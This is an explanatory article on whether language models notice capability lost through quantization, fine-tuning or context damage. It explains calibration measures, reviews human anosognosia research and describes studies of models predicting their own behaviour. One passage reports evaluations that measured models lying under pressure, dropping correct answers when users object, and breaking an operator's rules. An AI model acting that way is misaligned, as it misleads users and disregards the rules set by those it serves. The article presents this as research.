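# Whether AI systems can detect their own loss of capability after modification

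## What it would mean for a model to notice its own decline

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers usually modify a model after its initial training. They may compress it to fit cheaper hardware or train it further for a particular job, and the software around it may trim the text it works from. Any of these changes can make the model lose abilities, sometimes without anyone intending it. The question is whether the model's own output reveals the loss. For example, its confidence might drop when its accuracy does, or it might answer correctly when asked whether something is wrong with it.

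People with brain damage are sometimes unaware of the deficits it causes, a condition neurologists call anosognosia. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) applies the term to compressed models. This unawareness matters in practice because someone who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to double-check is worse off if its accuracy falls but its confidence stays the same.

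### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write an essay, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the essay is finished.

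Three things determine the probabilities. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. The context is the text the model is working from, including what it has already written. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes when it applies the weights to the context. A new prompt changes the context and the activations but not the weights.

When a user asks a model how good it is at arithmetic, the model generates its reply token by token, using the same weights it uses to do arithmetic. This process includes no separate measure of how well the model is doing. A change that damages the model's arithmetic could therefore also distort its reply, or leave the reply unchanged.

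### What developers change

Modification here means any change to a trained model's weights, activations or context. The three kinds in everyday use are quantization, fine-tuning and context damage.

Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, and a 4-bit number only 16. Suppose the 16 allowed levels run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4, an error of 0.03. A weight of 0.41 also becomes 0.4, so the difference between the two is lost. A weight of 0.92 is above the highest level, so it becomes 0.7. Practical methods reduce these errors by choosing the levels separately for small groups of weights, but the weights still change slightly, and the errors carry through all the later computation.

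Developers usually store weights at 16 bits, so storing them at 4 bits makes a model up to four times smaller (*QTALE*, 2026). Accuracy often drops only slightly. According to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), careful 4-bit and 8-bit versions can keep more than 99% of the original accuracy on standard tests. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) mostly found losses of 1–4%, but one 4-bit model lost 14% on recognising toxic comments and an 8-bit one lost 17% on judging whether film reviews were positive.

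The number of bits alone does not predict how much capability a quantized model loses. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 76 quantized configurations and found that the loss also depended on the model's size, the method and the task. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), quantizing Llama-3.1-70B to 4 bits reduced the memory it needed from 148.2 to 53.6 gigabytes and its accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1%. At 8 bits, where the rounding should be finer, its accuracy fell to 65.1%, and that of another 70-billion-weight model fell from 94.8% to 11.2%. These 8-bit losses seem to come more from a bad fit between those models and that particular 8-bit method than from rounding itself.

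Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The most familiar example is instruction tuning, which uses instructions paired with suitable responses to turn a raw text predictor into a model that answers questions. A variant that needs fewer computing resources trains only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. In fine-tuning, the change is intended and any loss of capability is a side effect. A model fine-tuned on legal documents may get better at those and worse at something nobody thought to test.

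In context damage, the text a model works from is lost, corrupted or overloaded, while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a case in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can look back at why it made an edit. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, and Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

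Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problem at first, and the company credits user reports with leading it to the fault. In its account, Anthropic mentions no case of Claude pointing out that its reasoning was missing, but it doesn't describe anyone looking for one either.

Researchers also alter a model's activations directly while it is running. Few users will encounter this kind of change, but it is useful for experiments because the researcher knows exactly what changed, where, and by how much.

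### Changed, weakened or harmful

Asking whether a model notices its own decline combines three questions that need separate answers: whether someone changed the model, which abilities it lost, and whether the change makes it harmful.

Izawa and colleagues worked mainly on the first. They asked quantized models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and how many bits each of their weights took up. A model that answered all of these correctly would still not know what it had lost. In the Finnish results, an 8-bit Llama that correctly reported its 8 bits, and inferred that it must be in better shape than a 4-bit version, would have been wrong by 27 percentage points. Conversely, a model might rightly become less confident about long sums without producing any sign that its weights are different.

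Loss of capability and harmfulness are separate problems. A quantized model that has become bad at arithmetic is not necessarily more likely to harm its users, whereas a fine-tuned model might keep all its skills and start giving dangerous advice. The fine-tuned model could estimate its own test scores perfectly, and those estimates would not reveal that its advice had become dangerous.

Noticing a decline also requires a comparison over time. A model that predicts it will answer 60% of questions correctly, and does, estimates its present ability accurately. To report a decline, it would also need a record, in its weights or its context, that it used to answer 80% correctly, and it would have to compare the two figures.

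*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes of altering a model's activations: whether the model still gets the task right, whether the alteration changes its behaviour or internal state at all, and whether the model can report the alteration. A model can react to a change and still fail to describe it. It can also give a plausible description unrelated to what happened.

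### Where to look for a self-assessment

Self-assessment covers any estimate that a model gives of its own performance, and researchers have several places to look for one.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token probability. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) computes the probability of an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the model's confidence in it is 0.72. This measure has the advantage of not requiring the model to talk about itself. But it reflects the wording as well as the content, so a correct answer with unusual phrasing can score low.

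Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. It is available even when the developer doesn't release token probabilities, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) notes that non-experts find it easier to understand. The paper also found that, across 12 models and 38 tasks, models' reports of their effort and ability on a task predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did, especially on the more challenging tasks. A negative result may therefore partly reflect the choice of question.

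Another approach is to ask a model to predict whether it will succeed before it attempts a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models 1,140 programming tasks, asked for the probability of success on each, and separately had the models attempt them. They switched off the hidden reasoning that some models do before replying, because a model could otherwise use it to solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model expected to succeed more often than it did.

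*Blind Spots* (2026) ran a similar test on tasks that a model carries out by typing computer commands, and found that models overestimated their success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points. On the harder of the two task sets, all the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell, so the overestimate grew by 2 or 3 points. A modified model's self-assessment could likewise move in the right direction but not far enough. However, the experiment made the tasks harder without changing the models. A model that has itself become weaker faces familiar-looking questions, so it may have less evidence that it should lower its predictions.

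A model can also give verbal self-reports. It can describe itself in general terms, for example as careful or good at mathematics, and researchers can check the description against measured behaviour, as *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) does. It can also report an anomaly, either by answering yes when asked whether something about it is different or by raising the matter unprompted. These forms of self-assessment may not agree. For example, a modified model could show lower token probabilities and still describe itself as an expert.

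### One hundred questions

Take a model that answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, stating a confidence of 0.8 each time. Someone then modifies it, and on the same questions it gets 60 right. Consider three things its confidence might do:

- In case (a), it falls to 0.6 on every answer.
- In case (b), it stays at 0.8 on every answer.
- In case (c), it becomes 0.9 on the 60 right answers and 0.65 on the 40 wrong ones.

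The simplest measure is overconfidence, the mean confidence minus the share of correct answers. In (a) it is zero and in (b) it is 20 percentage points. In (c) the mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.80, so overconfidence is again 20 points. This measure therefore misses the difference between (b) and (c).

Calibration error is a more detailed measure. It is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. To compute it, researchers group the answers by confidence, take the absolute gap within each group, and average the gaps weighted by group size. Case (b) has one group and an error of 20 points. Case (c) has two groups. The answers at 0.9 confidence were all right, a gap of 10 points, and the answers at 0.65 were all wrong, a gap of 65 points. The weighted average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 65 = 32 points. So (c) scores worse than (b), even though most people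 would rather have the model in (c).

They would be right to, and AUROC shows why. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. In (b) every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. In (c) the right answer has the higher confidence in all 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs, so AUROC is 1.0. A user who knew this could discard every answer in (c) with confidence below 0.9 and keep the 60 correct ones, while no cut-off in (b) would separate right answers from wrong ones.

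| | Right answers | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before modification | 80 | 0.80 | 0 points | 0 points | 0.5 |
| (a) | 60 | 0.60 | 0 points | 0 points | 0.5 |
| (b) | 60 | 0.80 | 20 points | 20 points | 0.5 |
| (c) | 60 | 0.80 | 20 points | 32 points | 1.0 |

Psychologists have long distinguished these two properties. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) uses "bias" for the overall level of confidence and "sensitivity" for the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme version of (c), in which someone reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. That person has perfect sensitivity but is severely overconfident.

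Case (a) is the strongest candidate for noticing, since it is the only one in which average confidence falls along with average accuracy. But the model's confidence in (a) does not identify which 40 answers are wrong. In (c), confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, yet its average is the same as before the modification, so anyone watching only that average would conclude that nothing had happened.

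Even (a) may not show which ability a model has lost. Suppose 50 of the questions were arithmetic and 50 were history, and the model got 40 right in each before a modification that damaged only its arithmetic. It now gets 20 right in arithmetic and still gets 40 in history. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, that matches its overall accuracy but is 20 points too high for arithmetic and 20 points too low for history. Being good at judging single answers doesn't settle this either. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B was better calibrated than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but worse at ranking whole tasks by how well it did on them.

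AUROC tends to fall when task performance falls, which makes it hard to interpret for modified models. Fleming and Lau give the limiting case of someone who guesses at random between two options. Half the answers are right, but only by luck, so the person has no way to tell which. If a model's AUROC drops after compression, then, the model may be no worse at judging its answers than before, but have less information to judge them with. One remedy, which Servajean and Servajean recommend for AI systems, is to divide the amount of information in the confidence ratings by the amount in the answers. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings capture all the available information. However, the standard method works only for two-choice tasks, and recent work has questioned whether the ratio is as independent of task performance as its users had assumed.

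### Scoring a report that something is wrong

Yes-or-no reports need slightly different measures. The hit rate is the share of modified runs in which the model reports a change. The false-alarm rate is the share of sham runs in which it reports one. A sham run is a control trial in which the researcher asks the usual questions but has altered nothing. A hit rate means very little without a false-alarm rate, because a model that always reports a change would have a perfect hit rate without detecting anything.

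The usual way to combine the two is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how well an observer separates a signal from noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.52 for 70% and about −0.52 for 30%. A model that reports a change in 70% of modified runs and 30% of sham runs therefore has a d′ of about 1.05. A model that reports a change in 90% of both kinds of run has a d′ of zero.

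AUROC applies here too, with modified and sham runs in place of right and wrong answers. For yes-or-no answers, it equals one half plus half the difference between the two rates, which gives 0.7 for the first of those models and 0.5 for the second. If the model also states how certain it is, AUROC can reflect differences in certainty between modified and sham runs, even when the yes-or-no answer is always the same.

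## Anosognosia: how brain damage can remove awareness of the damage

A stroke on one side of the brain can paralyse the opposite side of the body, which doctors call hemiplegia. Most patients know they are paralysed, but some insist they can raise the arm, clap or climb stairs, sometimes even after trying and failing. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski described such patients in 1914 and coined the word anosognosia, from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". Neurologists now also use it for people who are unaware of their blindness, language problems or memory loss.

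Two patients can have the same paralysis while only one of them knows about it. This lets researchers study awareness of a deficit separately from the deficit, and work out which steps lie between losing an ability and being able to report the loss.

### What patients say and do

Some patients explain away their paralysis. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) gives the example of a patient who claims to have just walked to the bathroom and to be too tired to do it again. Some deny the paralysis but accept the other effects of their stroke. Others admit that they are paralysed and then try to stand up and walk.

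Awareness also varies from moment to moment. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) reports that a patient may answer appropriately and then deny the paralysis a few moments later. Some patients deny it in words but act as if they knew about it, which researchers call implicit awareness.

Being unaware of a deficit is different from being unconcerned about it. A patient with anosodiaphoria, another of Babinski's terms, can correctly say that an arm is paralysed but doesn't seem to mind, and may behave as if nothing had changed. An interviewer who asked only whether the arm was weak would find this patient's awareness normal.

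Andrade, Guieysse and colleagues (2023), in *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, propose that unawareness of impairment comes from damage to the brain's system for detecting errors, and unconcern about it from damage to the emotional system that makes errors matter. Their evidence for the claim about unawareness comes from 51 people who were cognitively normal but had a protein linked to Alzheimer's in their brains. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical response to noticed mistakes during a word-memory test. Over five years, the response shrank and awareness of cognitive difficulties declined in the 15 people who developed Alzheimer's, while the response grew in the 36 who stayed well. For the claim about unconcern, the researchers rely on an existing theory of emotion and decision-making.

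### Measuring unawareness

The simplest test for anosognosia is an interview. A widely used scale from 1986 gives a score of 0 to patients who mention the paralysis when asked about their general health, and 1 to those who mention it only when asked about the strength of their limbs. Patients who admit it only after the examiner has demonstrated it score 2, and those who never admit it score 3. The scale is quick to use at the bedside, but a patient may fail to mention a paralysed arm because pain seems more important. Beccherle and colleagues also warn that patients who are interviewed repeatedly may learn the expected answers.

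Another method compares the patient's account with that of someone who knows them. In one such test, patients look at drawings of twelve tasks that need both hands or both legs and rate how well they could do each. A caregiver rates the patient on the same tasks, and the difference between the two ratings measures the patient's unawareness. The test also includes one-handed and impossible actions, to catch patients whose answers make no sense. Because the test depends less on speech, it works better for people with damage to the left side of the brain, who often have trouble with language. In a group of 33 such patients, 40% showed signs of anosognosia on the test.

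Researchers can also compare predicted with actual performance. Bastin, Giacomelli and colleagues did this in *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2021) with 44 people whose memory had declined but who did not have dementia. The participants studied 20 pairs of words, then saw the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second. When they couldn't, they predicted whether they would recognise it among five options. Over the next four years, 23 of them developed Alzheimer's. At the start, those 23 had overestimated how many words they would recognise, and their predictions had been no better than chance. They had no such difficulty with a version of the test based on general knowledge. Their ratings of their own everyday memory also differed more from their relatives' ratings than the other participants' did, so in this case the two methods gave consistent results.

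Estimates of how common anosognosia is depend heavily on the method and timing of assessment. For paralysis after a stroke, Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, reports figures from under 20% to over 50%. One group of researchers counted only patients who scored at least 2 on an interview scale and found rates of 10–18%. Unawareness also tends to fade. A study that followed 58 patients with right-sided brain damage found it in 18% after a week and 5% after six months, although some of the drop may be due to patients learning what to say.

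Unawareness of memory loss can exceed 60% in Alzheimer's disease, according to *The use of virtual reality as a perspective-taking manipulation to improve self-awareness* (Latgé-Tovar, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024). *The neurological implications of metacognition* (Hulbig, 2026) gives 20–30% for early Alzheimer's and the milder impairment that can precede it.

### Why patients do not notice

Missing sensory evidence may make anosognosia worse, but it can't fully explain it. An early explanation was that patients never receive evidence of their paralysis. Many people with a paralysed left arm also have neglect, a failure to attend to the left side of space, and some have lost feeling in the arm. Someone who neither feels the arm nor looks at it might not discover that it no longer moves. But neglect and anosognosia can each occur without the other. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative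 Aspects of Anosognosia* (Gainotti, 2026) adds that patients who have both still deny the weakness when an examiner shows them the arm on their right side, where their attention is intact. In one case, treatment with prism glasses, which shift what the wearer sees to one side, improved a patient's neglect but not the anosognosia.

More recent theories concern how the brain monitors movement. When a person decides to move an arm, the brain sends a command to the muscles and also predicts what the movement will feel and look like. A process called a comparator then checks the prediction against the feedback and signals any mismatch. The brain corrects small mismatches without the person noticing, but large ones reach awareness. A patient who still forms the intention and the prediction, but is no longer aware of the mismatch, could experience a movement that never happened.

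Two experiments support this idea. In 2008, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues showed patients a realistic false hand in place of their own. The patients were more likely to believe the motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move it than when they had expected someone else to move it. In 2012, Francesca Garbarini and colleagues blindfolded three patients and asked them to draw lines with the good hand and circles with the paralysed one. The lines came out rather oval, which happens when people plan two different hand movements at once. The patients' brains were evidently still planning movements for the paralysed hand.

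It is less clear what goes wrong with the comparator. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* (Preston and Newport, 2014) discusses three possibilities: the brain ignores the mismatch, the comparator is broken, or a mismatch now has to be much larger to reach awareness. A broken comparator would not easily explain why many patients recover awareness within weeks. It also doesn't fit the case of GG, a patient who was unaware of both his paralysis and the errors he made with his good arm. When researchers distorted what he saw of his reaches, he partly corrected for the distortion without noticing either the distortion or his corrections, so his brain must still have been making some comparison.

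Preston and Newport tested the third possibility on 22 healthy people, who reached for targets while seeing only a cursor that stood for their hand. In one condition, they first made 80 practice reaches in which the cursor's path was off by 2 to 10 degrees in a random direction. In the other, the cursor was accurate during practice. They then made 56 more reaches and judged whether the cursor showed their own movement or one the computer had altered. They accepted 68.7% of the movements as their own after the noisy practice and 62.9% after the accurate practice, although they aimed equally well in both conditions. So the threshold for noticing a mismatch can shift, at least slightly, in a healthy brain. The evidence on whether a stroke shifts it far enough to hide a paralysed arm comes mainly from GG.

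Patients might also have a motive to deny their paralysis, because denial could protect them from distress. Babinski noticed that some of his patients had feared paralysis for years and then seemed not to notice it when it came. Clinicians still see patients who readily describe minor complaints but make implausible excuses for a motionless arm. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Besharati, Forkel and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of emotion directly by inducing positive and negative feelings in patients. Negative feelings improved the patients' awareness, and positive ones had no effect. Emotion therefore seems to affect awareness, but the simplest version of the theory might predict the opposite result, that more distress would strengthen denial.

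Two other findings count against motivated denial as a full explanation. Anosognosia for paralysis appears to be more common after damage to the right side of the brain than to the left, even when researchers allow for language problems and neglect, although paralysis is presumably just as unwelcome on either side of the body. And some people with Alzheimer's underestimate their abilities, which a protective motive would not lead them to do. A modified version of the theory can explain the difference between the two sides by proposing that damage to the right side of the brain weakens control of emotion and leaves patients unable to tolerate the bad news.

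None of these theories easily explains how the belief survives so much contrary evidence. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues, 2021) points out that patients with anosognosia fall more often than other stroke patients and hear about their paralysis from doctors and family, yet don't change their minds. The problem may therefore lie in how they update their beliefs. Earlier research supports this idea, since it found such patients overconfident and inflexible in a verbal information-gathering task. But a person can be unaware of one deficit and fully aware of another, so a general failure to update beliefs can't be the only cause. Most researchers now think anosognosia results from a combination of causes, which may differ between patients.

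### The Cognitive Awareness Model

The Cognitive Awareness Model arranges several of these causes as stages of one process. The psychologists Sharon Agnew and Robin Morris proposed it in 1998 to explain unawareness of memory loss in Alzheimer's disease. Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026), in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, describe its four components. Suppose a retired teacher believes that she has an excellent memory, and then forgets that her granddaughter was coming to lunch:

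1. Her store of self-knowledge, which the model calls the personal database, contains the belief that she rarely forgets things.
2. Incoming evidence arrives when her granddaughter rings the doorbell and she realises that she has prepared nothing.
3. A comparator checks this event against the stored belief and detects a mismatch.
4. An updating process revises the store, so that she now believes her memory is less reliable than it was.

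Later versions add a metacognitive awareness system, which receives information from the comparator and the store and makes it conscious. Only then can she tell anyone about the problem. Each failure has a different result:

| What fails | What happens | Form of unawareness |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming evidence | There is nothing to compare with the stored belief | No separate name in the model; resembles the lost-feedback explanation of paralysis |
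| Comparator | She forgets the lunch, but nothing marks this as unusual for her | Executive anosognosia |
| Updating | She notices the lapse at the time, but her belief about her memory stays the same | Mnemonic anosognosia |
| Metacognitive awareness system | The comparator detects the mismatch, but she never becomes conscious of it, although it may still affect her mood or behaviour | Primary anosognosia |

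*The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) uses the term "petrified self" for the stable but outdated self-image that results from failed updating. People with Alzheimer's usually remember the distant past better than recent events, so they may judge their memory by what they learned about it before they became ill. In one study, patients estimated their performance more accurately after taking a test than before it, but an hour later their estimates were as inaccurate as they were at the start. The patients could evidently use the evidence while it was fresh but couldn't retain the conclusion.

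A faulty comparator could also leave a person's self-image out of date, because someone who never detects a mismatch has no reason to update it. Some studies find that people with Alzheimer's are poor at judging their individual answers, and Andrade and colleagues' recordings suggest that error detection weakens. Sigala and colleagues consider it an open question which of the two routes matters more.

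They also report that the evidence for the model is uneven. A review that applied it to three conditions drew on eight studies of Alzheimer's, but only one of frontotemporal dementia and one of acquired brain injury. In another review, 12 of 15 studies found a significant relationship between lower awareness of deficits after traumatic brain injury and worse executive function, meaning the planning and monitoring abilities that the comparator is supposed to depend on. The model can account for the other three studies because it allows unawareness to come from failed updating too, so these correlations are a weak test of it.

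### Recognising a failure without learning from it

Kirsch and colleagues tested belief updating in 26 people who had recently had a stroke on the right side of the brain. All had a paralysed left arm, and 11 had anosognosia. The researchers put an everyday object on the table and asked each patient how well they could use it with both hands to do a task, which was putting on gloves, using a knife and fork, or buttoning a shirt. Patients answered on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely well). They then had up to a minute to try the task, rated how well they had done, and estimated again how well they could do it. They also rated their confidence in each answer. Each patient did this once with an object on the left side of the table and once with a different object on the right. No patient could do any of the tasks, so the correct rating was always 0.

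Before trying, the patients with anosognosia rated their ability much higher than the other patients did. After trying, most of them recognised that they had failed, equally well on both sides of the table. The sides differed only when patients estimated their ability again. The new estimates stayed close to their ratings of the failed attempt on the right, but rose again on the left, where neglect affects attention, as most patients went back towards their original belief. One patient admitted failing to put on the gloves but added, "If we were at home, this would be no problem."

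Kirsch and colleagues describe the updating with a standard rule from Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (evidence − old estimate)

w = precision of the evidence ÷ (precision of the evidence + precision of the old estimate)

Precision is the inverse of uncertainty, so a high-precision belief is one held firmly. The weight w determines how far the evidence moves the belief. Suppose a patient's self-rating is 9 and the attempt provides evidence of 1. If the belief and the evidence are equally precise, w is 0.5 and the new estimate is 9 + 0.5 × (1 − 9) = 5. If the old belief is nine times as precise as the evidence, w is 0.1 and the new estimate is 8.2. The patient sees the same failure and rates it equally accurately in both cases, but barely changes their self-rating in the second.

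The researchers couldn't measure precision directly, so they tried two substitutes. One version of the rule calculated w from patients' confidence ratings. The other used their scores on standard tests of neglect, with w equal to 1 for a patient with no neglect and smaller for patients with more. On the right side of the table, neither version's predictions differed significantly from patients' actual estimates. On the left, the confidence version's predictions did differ significantly, and the neglect version's came closer. Patients' stated confidence was therefore a poor guide to how much they learned from failing on that side.

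These results come from 11 patients who made one attempt on each side, and some of the differences were only just statistically significant. Kirsch and colleagues don't present poor updating as a full explanation, particularly since the patients overestimated themselves on both sides before they tried. The finding that most patients recognised their failure is better supported, because other researchers have often seen the same thing. They call it emergent awareness, which appears only when the person runs into the problem. An older theory of brain injury held that people must know in general that they have a deficit before they can notice it in action. Patients who notice a particular failure but still believe they have the ability are evidence against that claim.

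### Seeing oneself from outside

Some patients know more about their condition than they reveal when asked directly. An examiner can ask how well the patient could tie a knot, or how well the examiner could tie one in the patient's state. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) compared first-person and third-person questions like these in 17 stroke patients with anosognosia and 17 without. Those with anosognosia showed more awareness of their own paralysis when asked in the third person. The wording made no significant difference for the other patients.

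These patients may also misjudge other people. In a second experiment, both groups judged the abilities of another person posing as a patient, and those with anosognosia were somewhat less accurate, although the difference was not statistically significant. The contrast between judging oneself and judging others is clearer in Alzheimer's. Latgé-Tovar and colleagues describe a study in which patients overestimated their own performance but judged their spouses' accurately. The Cognitive Awareness Model allows for this because it has separate stores for knowledge about oneself and knowledge about others.

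Video can give patients an outside view of themselves. In 2009, Fotopoulou and colleagues reported the case of LM, a 76-year-old woman with a paralysed left side who claimed that she could walk and clap. They filmed her answering questions about her paralysis and played her a 90-second clip. She immediately said that she had not been very realistic, and she was still aware of the paralysis a month later. Her other test scores hadn't changed, except that she now scored above average for depression.

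At least two features of the recording could explain LM's recovery: it showed her as another person would see her, and she watched it when she wasn't trying to move. According to the comparator theory, an intention to move creates the false experience of movement, so watching a recording would remove the source of the error.

*Another perspective on anosognosia* (2015) describes two more patients, who watched their first videos 15 and 89 days after their strokes, according to *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease*. One had several sessions, and the other had only one, which also included a video of someone else. Both immediately became more aware of their paralysis, but the improvement didn't automatically extend to every activity. The researchers also built rapport and gave emotional support, so the video may not explain all of the improvement.

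*Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) found only nine treatment studies published since 2006, none of them a randomised trial. Three used video, with four patients in total. In the most recent of these, the patient improved dramatically and then relapsed. Gainotti notes that this patient found the new awareness extremely distressing and eventually tried to avoid further sessions.

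A larger study of a different condition raises doubts about whether patients need to see themselves. Of 40 people with schizophrenia, 21 watched a video of themselves recorded while they were psychotic, and 19 watched an actor portraying the same symptoms. Both groups gained insight into their illness, with no clear difference between them.

### What carries over to language models

A patient with anosognosia has lost a form of monitoring. Before the stroke they would have noticed a paralysed arm, and most people with similar paralysis do notice. A language model, however, may never have been able to notice changes in its abilities. If a quantized model doesn't report that it has become worse at arithmetic, calling it "unaware" only describes its output. To explain that output, researchers need to know whether any version of the model could have reported such a change.

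A stroke destroys tissue in some parts of the brain and leaves others intact, which may be why patients can sometimes recognise a deficit on video that they deny in person. Quantization, by contrast, typically affects weights throughout a model, including those it uses to describe itself, so the model may have no undamaged part to rely on.

Patients also receive evidence that a language model often lacks. Someone who tries to put on gloves can see the result, whereas a model that gives a wrong answer may never get any sign of the error. Even if a user corrects it, the correction lasts only as long as it stays in the context. The similarity to the patients whose estimates reverted after an hour is superficial, because those patients had lost the ability to form lasting memories, while the model was never built to update its weights from conversations. The studies of motivated denial also give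 no reason to think that a model has distress to avoid.

The research on patients is more useful as a source of questions about language models than as evidence about them. Does a model store knowledge of its own abilities, and does that knowledge go out of date when someone modifies the model? Does the model have any evidence of its current performance? Does any process compare that evidence with the stored knowledge? Does the result affect what the model reports? Izawa and colleagues based their experiment with quantized language models on anosognosia, but evidence that one of these steps exists and can fail in people is not evidence that a language model has it.

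Some of the methods used to test patients can also be used on models. Barkan and colleagues have already compared models' predictions with the models' actual results. Researchers can also ask a model to rate its performance after an attempt, or ask it the same question from different points of view. Some patients learn the answers that clinicians expect, and researchers face the same problem with models. A model trained on text about quantization might say that its arithmetic has probably suffered without having detected any change in itself.

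## Where a model's statements about its abilities come from

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many of 100 long multiplications it would get right, and it answers 70. Language models learn from text that includes a lot of writing about language models and their trouble with long arithmetic, so 70 may be a reasonable guess for any chatbot of that kind. Or the answer may depend on how well this particular model currently multiplies. It could be correct either way, so checking it wouldn't tell the user which explanation is right. The difference matters if somebody damages the model, because an estimate based only on text about similar models wouldn't account for the damage.

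### Why a general forecast misses individual damage

Say quantization cuts the chatbot's real score from 70 to 40. If 70 was a guess about chatbots in general, the rest follows quickly:

1. The forecast depends only on the questions and on general knowledge about AI systems.
2. Quantizing one model changes neither.
3. The forecast therefore stays at 70, and the model is now overconfident by 30 percentage points.

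A forecast that depended on the model's current ability to multiply could fall along with the score, though perhaps not by the right amount.

Step 2 is the weakest, because a model's general knowledge is in the same weights that quantization alters. Damage could distort that knowledge and so change the forecast, but it might raise the forecast as easily as lower it. A drop in confidence after a modification therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has detected a loss.

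Telling the model it has been quantized doesn't solve the problem. It could then predict how quantized models usually perform, but the Finnish health-records results show that a particular model can perform very differently.

To reflect damage, a model's forecast of its own performance has to depend on its current state. A model trained on its own past scores would have knowledge specific to itself, but that knowledge would be out of date after a modification, like the personal database in the Cognitive Awareness Model when it stops updating.

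### Predictions about oneself and about AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested how much of a model's self-description is about that model. They used 12 models, with three frontier models counted twice because each was run with and without reasoning. Nine evaluations measured how often each model did things like abandoning a right answer when the user objected, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, or answering exam questions correctly.

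Each evaluation covered a range of conditions, such as the 57 academic subjects in the exam. The models predicted their rate for each condition, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with behaviour, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. The researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", to see whether asking about the model itself improved the predictions.

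| Information given | Source of the prediction | Average correlation | Exam only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model's results on other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| The model's results on other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 | +0.19 |
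| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| None | Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 | +0.83 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking models about themselves did not. When the exact questions were shown, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 was within the margin of error. The models' answers about themselves matched other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as their own (+0.27). Frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones.

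When models could see the questions, their self-predictions still had a correlation of +0.12 with their behaviour after the researchers removed everything that other models' behaviour could explain. This is a small sign that the predictions reflected something specific to each model. Blandfort and Pawar are cautious about the figure, because it could also arise if a model happened to read the questions differently from the other models.

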